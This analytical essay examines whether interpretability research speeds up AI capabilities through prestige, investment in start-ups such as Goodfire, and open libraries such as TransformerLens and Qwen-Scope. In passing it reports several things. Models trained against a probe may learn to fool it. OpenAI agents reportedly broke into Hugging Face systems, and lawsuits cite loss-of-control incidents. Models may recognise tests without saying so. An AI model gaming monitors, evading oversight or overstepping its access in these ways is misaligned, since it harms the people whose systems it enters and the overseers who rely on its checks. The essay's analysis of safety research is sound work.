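*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) comes closer to the claim about image. Its author, Charbel-Raphaël, who had taught at AI safety bootcamps, writes that he feels part of safety research exists to legitimise capabilities research at the big labs, though he adds that this is not entirely specific to interpretability. Amodei, a lab chief, cites interpretability in his speech as a mark of good faith. This gives the claim some support but doesn't show why his lab funds the research.

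Charbel-Raphaël also calls interpretability a "honeypot" for junior researchers. At the end of ARENA's course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability. Apart Research, which holds weekend research events, drew 3.12 times as many participants to its interpretability hackathons as to its other hackathons. He complained that most of these newcomers would do more good in another part of safety research. The figures show how attractive the field is to people already at a safety event, but not whether a famous interpretability team makes hiring easier for a capabilities team in the same organisation.

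Companies openly use interpretability work to recruit interpretability researchers. Goodfire, for example, announced an interpretability research fellowship programme in October 2025. Finding out whether the field's prestige also helps capabilities teams recruit would require asking members of those teams why they chose their employer and what their next-best offer was.

### Whose admiration the field seeks

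Prestige might also change interpretability itself. In the April 2023 debate, one participant objected to efforts to quickly make the field more prestigious, and compared seeking approval from people who work on capabilities to drinking from a poisoned well. Much of the prestige in machine learning comes from these people, and they will give the most prestige to work that helps them.

This could happen without any instruction from management. Another participant suspected that researchers on Anthropic's interpretability team wanted their work to excite the people around them, and that better models excited those people most. A third expected the team to choose its research directions almost entirely by itself, with the company influencing it mostly through hiring and general culture. Nanda worried about the same thing for the field as a whole. He wanted researchers to earn status through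 rigorous understanding, and said he would be sad if status came from making models better.

The main reply was that the field gets good researchers by attracting wide interest. Anthropic's work on transformer circuits is so interesting that it draws people in, and they may then do excellent research that is useful for alignment. Another participant observed that many academics considered mechanistic interpretability too ambitious and chose topics that would more reliably yield papers. Visible successes might persuade them that it was worth trying.

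The objector admired the work on circuits but thought publishing it had probably been harmful, because it also attracts people who want to design better architectures. Hyena, whose designers credit this line of research, is an example. Improving models also seems easier and better paid than understanding them, so a reader who could do either has more reason to work on capabilities. This is a serious objection to publicity aimed at everyone, but less so to publicity aimed at established academics, many of whom would otherwise be writing capabilities papers.

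The reception of Cammarata's essay partly fits the objection, since the loudest praise came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability. One of them, Dean W. Ball, wrote that the day it was published might be among the most important in the history of deep learning. But they admired the work for roughly the reasons interpretability researchers would have wanted. Roon praised the essay for what it might do for alignment, which he hoped could now become a "normal science", and not for any help in designing models.

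### Whether the essays make better engineers

Interpretability researchers write unusually good explanations, and teachers use them. This speeds up AI development only if people learn machine learning from these explanations, become better at building models as a result, and would not have learned nearly as well from other materials. The weakest of these premises is that the explanations make people better at building models.

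Participants in the April 2023 debate argued at length about this premise, focusing on Olah's essays. One said the essays were among the most commonly used resources in university machine-learning classes, and inferred that people found them helpful for engineering. The same participant added that anyone trying to build very powerful AI as fast as possible would find them more promising than at least 95% of academic machine-learning research. A sceptic replied that most such classes do not aim to produce good engineers, and that teachers assign Olah's work because it is interesting and well presented, much as they teach proofs that engineers rarely need. The sceptic thought engineers would more often recommend advice on debugging or on using software libraries effectively.

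The two then discussed a bet on what good machine-learning engineers would name if asked for the ten best things to read to get better at their job. The sceptic offered even odds that none of Olah's interpretability pieces would be among the ten most mentioned, and privately put the chance of that at about 80%. The defender thought the top ten was a high bar, and would bet on Olah only at 2 to 1, risking $1 to win $2. A bettor breaks even at those odds if the chance of winning is one in three.

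The sceptic thought Olah had about a 20% chance of making the top ten, while the defender seems to have put it between a third and a half. Both therefore thought he would probably miss it, and they disagreed less than their arguments suggested. The exchange ended without a survey. Even if Olah had made the list, that would have shown that engineers recommend the essays, but not that the essays had made anyone a better engineer.

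A third participant asked which essays could have helped. Many were about image-recognition networks and had not improved those networks. Others were about recurrent networks, which transformers had largely replaced. One explained backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust each weight during training, but at least one public Stanford course contained a similar explanation. That essay is probably the most useful of them to an engineer, but it is hardly interpretability, since it explains how networks learn rather than what a trained network computes.

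In reply, another participant said that many courses assign articles from *Distill*, an online journal known for its illustrated explanations, and that the basic ideas carry over to newer models. Researchers often describe language models in terms borrowed from image networks, where edge detectors feed into detectors for more complex things. This shows that the articles shaped how people talk about networks, though a shared vocabulary does not necessarily help anyone train better networks.

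Amodei's description of building Claude supports the sceptic. He told Fridman that a surprising amount of the difficulty is software and performance engineering, and that even great discoveries usually depend on details, often very boring ones. An essay about what a neuron detects teaches little of this. Explanations can also leave readers with more confidence than skill. Charbel-Raphaël pokes fun at his younger self for spending five hours on induction heads and related ideas and coming away convinced he understood a great deal.

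Interpretability teaching has continued since that debate. Goodfire published a set of guest lectures from a Stanford course in autumn 2025. On the O'Reilly podcast, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic told AI developers that language models often plan several words ahead, even though they produce one at a time. Developers may find this fascinating without learning how to train a model better. Ameisen had earlier written a book for O'Reilly on building applications with machine learning, which probably helped its readers' engineering more than anything he has said about interpretability.

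## Investment drawn in by interpretability

Attention to interpretability can bring in money as well as people. Investors have put about $207 million into Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata works, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI discussed buying it for more than $5 billion. Whether such investment speeds up AI depends on what it funds. Money paid to researchers to find out how models work funds interpretability itself, so it isn't spillover. Spillover occurs when the money funds products that make models more capable or easier to sell. It also occurs when interpretability makes people more confident in AI generally, so that they invest more in frontier labs or buy more from them.

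If a start-up's product uses an interpretability method to make a customer's model more accurate, the improvement is a direct technical leak. The attention channel accounts only for how much sooner the improvement came because excited investors funded the work early.

### What Goodfire promised its investors

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. It has raised money three times, each time pitching investors on both better and safer models.

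| Round | Amount | Lead investor | On performance | On safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed | Less need for expensive retraining | Mitigating catastrophic risks |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Customers can improve their models' performance | Models that people can understand, guide and fix |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Hallucinations (invented facts) cut by half in one model | Models that are reliably steerable and safe |

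A press release carried by 01net set out the promises Goodfire made in its first funding round. In SVDaily's coverage of the second round, chief executive Eric Ho called the technology critical to "the next frontier of safe and powerful foundation models". Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced the third round, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and said the company was beginning to put more effort into how models are trained.

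When a company promises both understandable models and better performance, it is hard to tell which promise investors paid for. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) states the firm's thesis that AI will be everywhere and that people will not be comfortable letting black boxes govern their lives. But the post also advertises better performance, and a venture fund presumably expects a return whichever promise comes true.

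Anthropic joined Goodfire's 2025 funding round, its first direct investment in another company. Anthropic invested only $1 million, or 2% of the round, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site summarising a report by The Information. Having Anthropic as an investor probably helped Goodfire more than the money did.

Some of Goodfire's work has little to do with language models. The company has worked with the Arc Institute to study a DNA model, and it found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model from the company Prima Mente. Results like these could be valuable without making chatbots more capable.

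It also matters what the investors would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose they would have put the same amount, *M*, into another AI company. Let *a* be the share of Goodfire's spending that goes towards making models more capable, and *c* the same share for the other company. The change in spending on capabilities is

*M*(*a* − *c*)

If *M* is $207 million, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, Goodfire has diverted about $62 million from capabilities work. If *c* is only 0.2, it has added about $62 million to that work. These shares are invented, but many of the other companies an AI fund could back are trying to make models more capable. Goodfire's funding may therefore have slowed capabilities research slightly, unless its methods prove unusually useful for training.

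### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire hopes that its methods will be useful for training. Its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, proposed using interpretability to control what a model learns from each example in his February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He imagines training a model on sums worked out in a pirate's voice. The model gets better at maths, but it also starts to talk like a pirate.

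To separate the two lessons, Goodfire takes the features that a sparse autoencoder has found in the model and gives each feature *i* a score:

*s*ᵢ = (1/*T*) Σₜ *f*ᵢ,ₜ (*d*ᵢ · *g*ₜ)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *f*ᵢ,ₜ is how active the feature is at token *t*, and *d*ᵢ is the direction that represents it. The gradient *g*ₜ describes how a small change in the activations at that token would change the model's error. A score far from zero suggests that training on this text would affect the feature strongly. If these features include arithmetic and pirate speech, a suitable algorithm could keep arithmetic and discard pirate speech. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient does not work, because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. McGrath reports that other algorithms do work, though so far mostly on fairly simple behaviours.

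A developer could use this method for safety, for instance by having a language model check each lesson against written principles and reject the harmful ones. But McGrath also expects models to learn more from fewer examples, with a "dramatically better return to scale", meaning more improvement for the same amount of computing. If that happened in frontier models, it would be a large capabilities advance, and investors would have paid for it partly because they wanted safer AI.

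Goodfire's work on hallucinations is the most concrete result so far. The company trained a probe to detect them and used its output as the reward in reinforcement learning. This could teach the model to fool the probe while still making things up, so Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose activations the training could not change. It reports that the probe still worked on the trained model. Halving the number of facts a model invents makes it safer to rely on and easier to sell.

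McGrath and his co-founder Dan Balsam consider these methods immature and think they probably should not be used on frontier models yet, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, which introduces a March 2026 interview with them. McGrath also writes that Goodfire is not trying to build AI that improves itself.

After Goodfire's $150 million funding round, one critic in the forum thread "themanxloiner's shortform" thought the company would make interpretability harder overall, because a model trained against the available tools may learn to evade them. The critic also asked how Goodfire could avoid helping to build superintelligence if its customers were companies trying to build it.

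McGrath replied that the leading labs would make "terrible customers" and were unlikely to become major ones. He said there are only a few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any deal big enough to be worthwhile would give the lab a strong reason to develop the technology itself. Goodfire would also have trouble fitting its methods into a lab's training system without revealing how they worked. But he did not rule out selling to the labs. He thought monitoring tools were almost certainly harmless, and he could imagine selling alignment techniques that also gave a "small but bounded capabilities uplift".

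The critic was not fully convinced, since most of the money in AI seemed to be in training frontier models. The critic expected a lab to eventually buy the company.

### OpenAI's offer and the work that followed

Within the year, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with the startup several times. OpenAI was trying to understand security incidents at the time, including one in the summer of 2026 in which its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

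According to IT之家's summary, a senior OpenAI executive suggested either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. No purchase followed, because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers. Their reasoning is hard to reconcile with McGrath's earlier view of the labs as customers, though the managers may have had smaller developers in mind.

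OpenAI's $5 billion offer for Goodfire shows that interpretability had become valuable to a frontier lab, but most of the money would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders rather than into capabilities. If OpenAI had paid in cash, it would have had less to spend on computing, at least until its investors replaced the money. The acquisition could still have sped up OpenAI's research by giving it sole use of Goodfire's staff and methods.

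On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a smaller arrangement, in which Goodfire and three other outside organisations will work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to examine models while OpenAI trains them, looking for known risks and for unexpected behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss.

The other three do work closer to inspection. Apollo Research, for example, will publish two reports and assess whether OpenAI's training gave models any incentive to subvert their developers' control. Goodfire's stated task is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the extra help with interpretability but thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

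Contract work can still make AI safer, depending on which faults Goodfire finds and what OpenAI would have done without its help. If Goodfire discovers that a model is learning to deceive its testers, and OpenAI would otherwise have released the model without noticing, the benefit is almost entirely to safety. But if OpenAI would have noticed the problem anyway and stopped for three weeks to trace it, and Goodfire traces it in one, then a repair made purely for safety speeds up capabilities, because the model is ready two weeks earlier.

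Ai2, the non-profit behind the open language model Olmo, describes an experiment by Goodfire on a stage of Olmo's training that uses examples of preferred answers. This stage improved the model's general capabilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's tool predicts, before a full run, which behaviours such training will strengthen, and can help trace an unwanted change to the data responsible. With a tool like this, a developer can remove the harmful side effect and keep the gain in capability. Without one, a cautious developer might have had to give up the gain to avoid the side effect.

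Judged by its stated aims, Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly safety research. Security failures prompted OpenAI's interest, and the plan focuses on misbehaviour rather than test scores. This classification is provisional because outsiders will see only what Goodfire publishes. If most of the repairs turn out to address weak reasoning or wasted training data, the work will have been capabilities research despite its stated aims.

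The arrangement might also reassure OpenAI's customers and investors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the agreement came soon after California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents involving a loss of control. But it is far from certain to reassure them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that the assessors have very narrow access and cannot read the company's internal messages.

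### Other companies and public money

Smaller interpretability companies make similar promises. Guide Labs, which has raised $9.3 million, designs language models so that people can inspect them. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a model that can trace each word it produces to the user's input, to concepts a person can understand, and to its training data. The company also says Steerling-8B performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

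If the interpretable design caused that saving, it would be a striking direct leak, because data and computing are among the main costs of a new model. The comparison cannot establish this, because models differ in data quality and many details of training, and "within range" could cover a noticeable gap. A fair test would train an ordinary model of the same size on the same data. Guide Labs has more often claimed only that its design does not sacrifice performance, which would be enough to attract customers who want explanations.

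Resect AI, a start-up in Washington state, raised $25 million in September 2026 for software that monitors a model's internal activity and intervenes before a hallucination reaches the user. SiliconANGLE's *Resect launches with $25M to reduce hallucinations in AI models* (2026) describes the product as an accountability layer for businesses that use AI. The software could make existing models easier to sell to banks or hospitals, where invented facts are especially harmful, but it would not help anyone train a stronger model.

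Governments fund interpretability as well. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation granted Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets academics run experiments on the insides of very large models. The project's team also develops the nnsight software library. The grant is for interpretability itself and no investor expects a product from it, so any spillover would come through the people the project trains and the software it produces.

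### Two and a half hours of spending

All of these sums are tiny by AI industry standards. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could spend up to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, mostly on chips and data centres. Goodfire's $207 million, together with the funding for Guide Labs and Resect and the Northeastern grant, comes to about $250 million, or roughly 0.03% of that amount.

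The comparison is rough, because Goodfire raised its money over 18 months rather than one year. A research start-up also spends much of its money on salaries, while capital spending buys equipment and buildings. The total leaves out what the frontier labs pay their own interpretability teams. But even if the true total were ten times larger, it would be only a third of one per cent of the capital spending. Goodfire may affect the pace of AI in other ways, but its funding does not add noticeably to the amount of money in the industry.

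### Does understanding AI make people spend more on it?

Someone worried about spillover could reply that interpretability's effect on confidence matters more than the size of these investments. If interpretability persuaded companies and investors that AI was under control, and the four companies raised their capital spending by 1% as a result, the increase would be $7.4 billion, about 36 times everything Goodfire has raised. An increase of 0.03% would match Goodfire's total.

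This is a good reason not to dismiss the attention channel just because the start-ups are small, but it is not evidence that the effect exists. An effect of that size would be almost impossible to see in total spending, which changes for many larger reasons, so researchers would need to look at individual decisions. They could offer businesses the same AI product with the same error rate, tell half of them that engineers can trace how it reaches its answers, and compare what each group will pay. The error rate has to be the same because a buyer may pay for fewer hallucinations without caring how the supplier prevents them. Records of cancelled purchases would also help if customers had said they refused a product because nobody could explain it. To study investors, researchers could check whether AI companies' share prices rise after unexpected interpretability results.

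Goodfire's backers and competitors mostly make assertions. Menlo Ventures predicts that people will reject black boxes. Contrary Research, which writes for technology investors, argues that the opacity of AI models hides what can go wrong and what new forms of intelligence might be possible. That is a reason to study the models, but it doesn't show that anyone spends more on AI they understand. The press release for Goodfire's first round cites a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one harmful consequence of unintended model behaviour. That suggests a market for more reliable AI, but those leaders' companies had evidently used the models without understanding them.

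Security testing is a closer parallel. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists "increasing adoption of AI" among the benefits of letting American and British government institutes test its products for weaknesses. If outside testing makes customers more willing to use AI, inspecting a model's internals might do the same. But OpenAI gives no figures, and it benefits from presenting safety work as good for business. Inspection can also reduce confidence, as it might when researchers find that a model's internals represent a situation as probably a test but its output does not mention this.

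The stock market in October 2026 gives little support to the idea that a better understanding of AI models sways investors. Cammarata's essay appeared on October 15 and drew unusually wide coverage, yet The Korea Times' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by more than 5.8% that month. Investors were worried about the cost of the AI boom, the debt financing it, and how soon it would produce returns. The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings* reduces Wall Street's concerns to how much the companies were spending and when it would pay off. With Anthropic, the lab best known for interpretability, investors were concerned about slower revenue growth.

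These reports do not rule out a small effect, because share prices might have fallen further without the good news about interpretability. They also describe traders of shares in very large companies, and a hospital choosing an AI system, or a fund deciding whether to invest in a frontier lab for ten years, may care more than those traders about whether anyone understands the technology.

Even if interpretability won over such customers, spending might not rise immediately. Hindustan Times' *The new maths* quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, saying in mid-2026 that $220 billion of investment would not provide enough capacity to meet that year's demand, and that he expected the same in 2027. While computing capacity is scarce, new customers mostly compete with existing ones for it. They could push up prices and encourage Amazon to build more later, but Amazon was already planning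 to build about as fast as it could.

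## Open libraries and their uses outside safety

Interpretability researchers release much of their software for free, and people outside safety research use it. Anyone can download it, including engineers who want to build stronger or cheaper models. But the most helpful uses for model developers depend on interpretability methods, so they are direct spillover. The software itself mostly saves people some programming they could have done themselves.

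### What TransformerLens does

The best-known library is TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda wrote in 2022 after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. He explains on the project page that he found excellent free software for training and using models, but very little for looking inside them. He took the main features from Garcon, a tool Anthropic's researchers built for their own use.

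A program that runs a language model normally discards the activations once it has used them. TransformerLens lets a researcher attach *hooks*, small functions that run at chosen points in the computation. A hook can save the activations at that point in a cache, or change them before the computation continues. In a typical experiment, the researcher runs a model on a text and saves the activations, then runs it again with some of them changed to see how the output differs.

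In a beginners' tutorial, StefanHex uses the library to find where GPT-2 stores a surname. Given the text "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", the model's most likely next word is "Hart". The tutorial then uses *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run into another:

1. Run the model on the same text with "Carroll" in place of "Hart", and cache the activations.
2. Attach a hook just after block 6, about halfway through the model. The hook will replace the activations at the word "Hart" with the ones cached at "Carroll".
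3. Run the model on the original text and read its prediction.

The prediction changes to "Carroll". All the other activations at that depth came from the sentence about Alex Hart, so the replaced ones must have carried the surname.

StefanHex then repeated the experiment for every layer and position. Information about the surname stays at the word "Hart" until around layer 10, when most of it moves to the last word of the text, where the model uses it to make its prediction. In a smaller model with only two layers, patching one attention head at a time identified a pair that together form an induction head. The tutorial is meant to get a beginner up to speed in a weekend using only a free online notebook.

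### From copying models to wrapping them

Until 2026, TransformerLens contained its own version of a transformer, and volunteers had to translate each new model into it. This let an experiment written for one model work on all the others. But translation was slow, and any small discrepancy could make the copy behave differently from the original. *TransformerLens 2.0*, the announcement Meyer wrote after taking over the project in 2024, lists missing models as one of users' most common complaints. At the time, the library covered about two dozen model families.

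Earlier versions of TransformerLens copied the models. Version 3.0, released on April 17, 2026, instead runs the standard Hugging Face implementations and wraps them in an adapter that gives the parts uniform names. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, reports that the library covers 48 architectures and 9,000 models.

This makes the library useful to more kinds of people. A scientist studying how transformers work in general can pick any model the library supports, but an engineer fixing a fault has to examine the model her company runs, and she needs the library's results to match that model's. Earlier versions rearranged a model's weights on loading to make analysis easier. Version 3.0 leaves them alone unless the user asks, so a company that has adapted a Qwen or Mistral model for its own product can inspect that model with little extra work.

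At launch, the new version lacked the old version's options for splitting a model across several chips, so models the size of Kimi K3 were hard to run. Larson describes its support for Mamba and hybrid models as a rough proof of concept.

### nnsight, SAELens and released autoencoders

The nnsight library works with any network written in PyTorch, not just transformers. It can also send experiments to shared models on the National Deep Inference Fabric, so researchers don't need their own chips. *eDIF* (2025) describes a compatible service for Europe. nnsight gives users the exact original model, but they have to learn a different set of names for each architecture. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) solved this by adding a thin layer of uniform names on top of nnsight, five months before TransformerLens 3.0 was released with much the same design.

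SAELens, which Joseph Bloom developed, trains and analyses sparse autoencoders. TransformerLens handed over its own autoencoder code to SAELens at version 2.0.

Some organisations also release trained autoencoders, which can save users more work than software does. Training an autoencoder for every layer of a model requires recording the model's activations over a large amount of text. A user can instead download a trained one and start searching for features the same day. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) credits Google's Gemma Scope as the first large open collection. Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope followed for other model families.

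### Research, teaching and AI agents

Most of the work shown on the TransformerLens page is interpretability research, including Nanda's study of grokking, an analysis of how a small model completes Python documentation, and a method for automating the search for circuits by patching one connection after another. Researchers could have done all of this with their own code. The library mattered most to those who had no engineers at a laboratory to help them.

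Researchers in other sciences also use autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites studies of how models represent language and retrieve documents. A linguist who wants to know how a model handles grammar may lack the money and skill to train an autoencoder, so she might do the study only if someone has released one. Her results would rarely help anyone build a stronger model.

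ARENA teaches interpretability through exercises written in TransformerLens. The exercises begin with building GPT-2 from scratch, the part a capabilities team would value most, but that part requires only PyTorch. The course also has an nnsight tutorial, so it doesn't depend on one library. The methods are spreading to other audiences too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook on AI agents, has a chapter on interpretability that teaches activation patching and sparse autoencoders as ways to find the causes of a model's failures.

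AI agents now use the libraries too. Orchestra Research's *AI Research SKILLs* is a free collection of 98 instruction packs for AI agents that do research. Four cover interpretability libraries, and others cover fine-tuning, data processing and distributed training. Orchestra Research reports that, in one demonstration, an agent used TransformerLens and SAELens to study how different training algorithms change a model, then wrote a paper on the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent instructed to test its hypotheses with patching experiments like StefanHex's.

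These agents are not yet as good as human experts. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and access to a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 131,072 features. An agent had to write test sentences, see which features responded, and choose the one that best matched the concept. The score averaged how strongly the feature responded to the concept, how well it avoided responding to similar texts, and whether amplifying it pushed the model's output towards the concept. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8, while features that human experts selected scored 85.6. The agents' features were close to the experts' at not responding to similar texts (92.9 against 98.9) but much worse at changing the output (31.5 against 57.8). The agents also often misread their own measurements.

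Tan and colleagues present this skill as a missing part of automated AI research, because agents that train models should also be able to check what those models have learned. The skill could also help an agent find out why a training run went wrong. Their experiment nearly required Gemma Scope, because every agent had to search the same set of features and there had to be expert choices to compare against.

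### Deleting layers with a Jacobian lens

An open release has also helped researchers make models smaller. *Depth pruning* saves computation by deleting whole blocks from a transformer, and the hard part is deciding which blocks to delete. A popular method from 2024 gives each block a score called Block Influence:

BI = 1 − cos(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the list of activations entering the block and *y* is the list leaving it. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, so a block that hardly changes the direction scores close to zero and looks safe to delete. The method averages this score over a sample of text. Its weakness is that later blocks may amplify a small change.

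Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026), in *Output-Aware Block Influence*, corrected for this with the *Jacobian lens*, which interpretability researchers had published earlier the same year. The lens is a matrix *J* for each layer, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the model's final layer. The new score is

1 − cos(*Jx*, *Jy*)

Suppose a block turns (10, 0) into (10, 1). The direction hardly changes, so the old score is about 0.005 and the block looks useless. But if later layers magnify the second number by 20, the lens turns the two lists into (10, 0) and (10, 20), and the new score of about 0.55 shows that the block matters a great deal.

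Lemoi and colleagues tried the scores on three open models. With eight blocks removed, the average accuracy on a set of standard tasks was as follows:

| Model | Unpruned | Block Influence | Lens alone | Block Influence measured through the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (36 blocks) | 58.1% | 38.2% | 29.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 blocks) | 55.7% | 30.9% | 25.0% | 37.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B (48 blocks) | 60.0% | 31.3% | 28.8% | 50.6% |

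The method in the "lens alone" column uses only the size of a block's estimated effect on the final layer, and it does worse than the old method. The lens helped only when the researchers combined it with a measure engineers already had. The gain was largest for Gemma, where pruning by the old score had removed a group of sensitive blocks in the middle of the model.

This is a better way to choose which blocks to prune, but it does not yet make a cheaper product. The best pruned models still lost between 9 and 18 points of accuracy, and Lemoi and colleagues did not measure how much faster the models ran.

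The study is a direct technical leak, because the new score depends on an interpretability method. The open release made the study easier to do. Lemoi and colleagues downloaded lenses that others had already fitted, chose models that already had one, and left the resources needed to fit a lens out of their calculations. Several of them are independent researchers, so they might not have done the study without the free lenses. A company could have fitted the lenses itself once the method was public.

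Other pruning work has weaker links to the open tools. *StructLens* (2026) introduces a method for analysing the structure of a model's internal representations and, as an exploratory application, uses it to choose which layers to remove. The method did better than simpler similarity measures on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Qwen-Scope as a tool for building models

Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes some of the most widely used open models, has released interpretability tools explicitly for model development. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models and is subtitled "Turning Sparse Features into Development Tools for Large Language Models". The team argues that interpretability should go beyond describing models and help developers control and improve them.

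One use is *steering*, which adds a feature's direction *d* to the model's activations *h* as it runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

A positive *α* strengthens the feature and a negative *α* suppresses it. When a Qwen model answered an English question partly in Chinese, the team found a highly active feature for Chinese, suppressed it, and got an answer in English. Anthropic traced a similar language fault in Claude Opus 4.6.

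The team also fixed this fault during training, by adding a penalty whenever the Chinese feature became too active while the model processed other languages. In one set of experiments, the share of answers with unwanted Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% in one with 8 billion.

For reinforcement learning, the team first tried steering models towards better answers. This failed because steering could not produce correct multi-step reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent. The team then used steering to produce bad answers for the model to learn to avoid. Models occasionally get stuck repeating themselves, but too rarely for ordinary training to correct it. The team generated more examples by strengthening the features that cause repetition, and repetition fell much faster than with ordinary training.

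The team concludes that the method does not uniformly improve general capability. The largest model in this experiment, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 76.6 to 82.4 on a multilingual mathematics test, compared with 77.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its score on a test of following instructions fell from 72.0 to 71.3, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 72.3.

One team estimated how repetitive a benchmark is from the features its questions activate, without testing a panel of models on it. Across 17 benchmarks, the estimates agreed well with actual test results (rank correlation about 0.85). Developers could use this to save money by running fewer test questions. The team also wrote safety training examples aimed at features that the existing data had missed. Replacing half of 8,000 ordinary examples with these raised accuracy at handling harmful and harmless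 requests from 71.75% to 77.75%, nearly as high as with 120,000 ordinary examples. The same kinds of tools can also help people weaken a model's safety behaviour.

In an older forum exchange, one participant argued that successful interpretability tools would be debugging tools, which speed up progress in other areas of computing. Another demanded one example of a substantial advance that such research had decisively influenced. Qwen-Scope supports the prediction that the tools would be used for debugging, but it isn't the example the second participant demanded, because repairing rare faults in mid-sized models is not a substantial advance in capability.

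Qwen-Scope is also poor evidence of spillover through shared tools. The Qwen team trained the autoencoders on its own pretraining data using techniques that other researchers had published, so it relied far more on those publications than on anyone's library. The release could itself cause such spillover if smaller companies use the autoencoders to improve products built on Qwen.

### What downloads, stars and citations show

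The project page for TransformerLens displays a running count of downloads, which doesn't measure how many people use the library. StefanHex's tutorial begins by installing the library in an online notebook, and a student who opens a fresh notebook every day may install it every time. Automated tests install software too. SAELens requires TransformerLens, so someone who only wants autoencoders may add to both counts. But an engineer at a company that keeps an internal copy may use the library for years without adding to the public total.

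According to Orchestra Research's *transformer lens interpretability*, a page of instructions for AI agents, the project has more than 2,900 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. A star is a bookmark showing that someone noticed the project, and people seldom remove stars from software they no longer use.

Citations are better evidence of what a library is used for, since a reader can look up the citing paper's topic. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026), for example, cites TransformerLens, which shows that people who study how to make models smaller know of the library. But researchers also cite software they have only considered or compared with their own.

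None of these figures shows what people would have done without the library. Larson planned a permanent user survey for TransformerLens, which would be a good place to ask users what they are trying to achieve and how long the work would have taken with the next-best tool. Those two questions would be enough.

### How much would have happened anyway?

The obvious substitute for these libraries is PyTorch, which has its own hooks. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of an experiment that sets three neurons in Llama 3.1 to a high value, which makes the model complete a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". The change takes six lines of code with PyTorch's hooks and three with nnsight. The paper also reports that activation patching on the same model took about a third of a second with each of four libraries: nnsight, TransformerLens and two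 alternatives.

A comparison of line counts understates the benefit, because a beginner can lose days to a hook attached in the wrong place. Nanda was an experienced researcher and still found the lack of tools extremely frustrating. But people who need a tool badly enough do write one. For *LogitLens4LLMs*, Wang (2025) wanted to apply the logit lens to newer Qwen and Llama models that existing tools did not support. Working independently, he wrote his own hooks for Hugging Face's versions of the models, with help from code another researcher had shared. *Interpreto* (2025) introduces another library and notes that many packages already offer similar functions.

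Frontier labs gain the least from open libraries. Anthropic had its internal library, Garcon, before TransformerLens existed, and TransformerLens copied it. Open libraries mostly save time for students, academics and small companies, who tend to work on weaker models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a standard knowledge test, when much better open models were available.

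A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. If *U* people use the libraries, each saves *h* hours a year, and a share *c* of the use serves capabilities research, the time saved for capabilities is

*U* × *h* × *c*

Suppose there are 3,000 users, about as many as TransformerLens has stars, and each saves 40 hours. That makes 120,000 hours, or about 60 years of full-time work. If 5% of the use is for capabilities research, the libraries add the equivalent of three capabilities researchers, or 0.03% of a workforce of 10,000. If the saving per user and the share of use for capabilities research were both five times larger, the libraries would add the equivalent of 75 researchers, or 0.75%.

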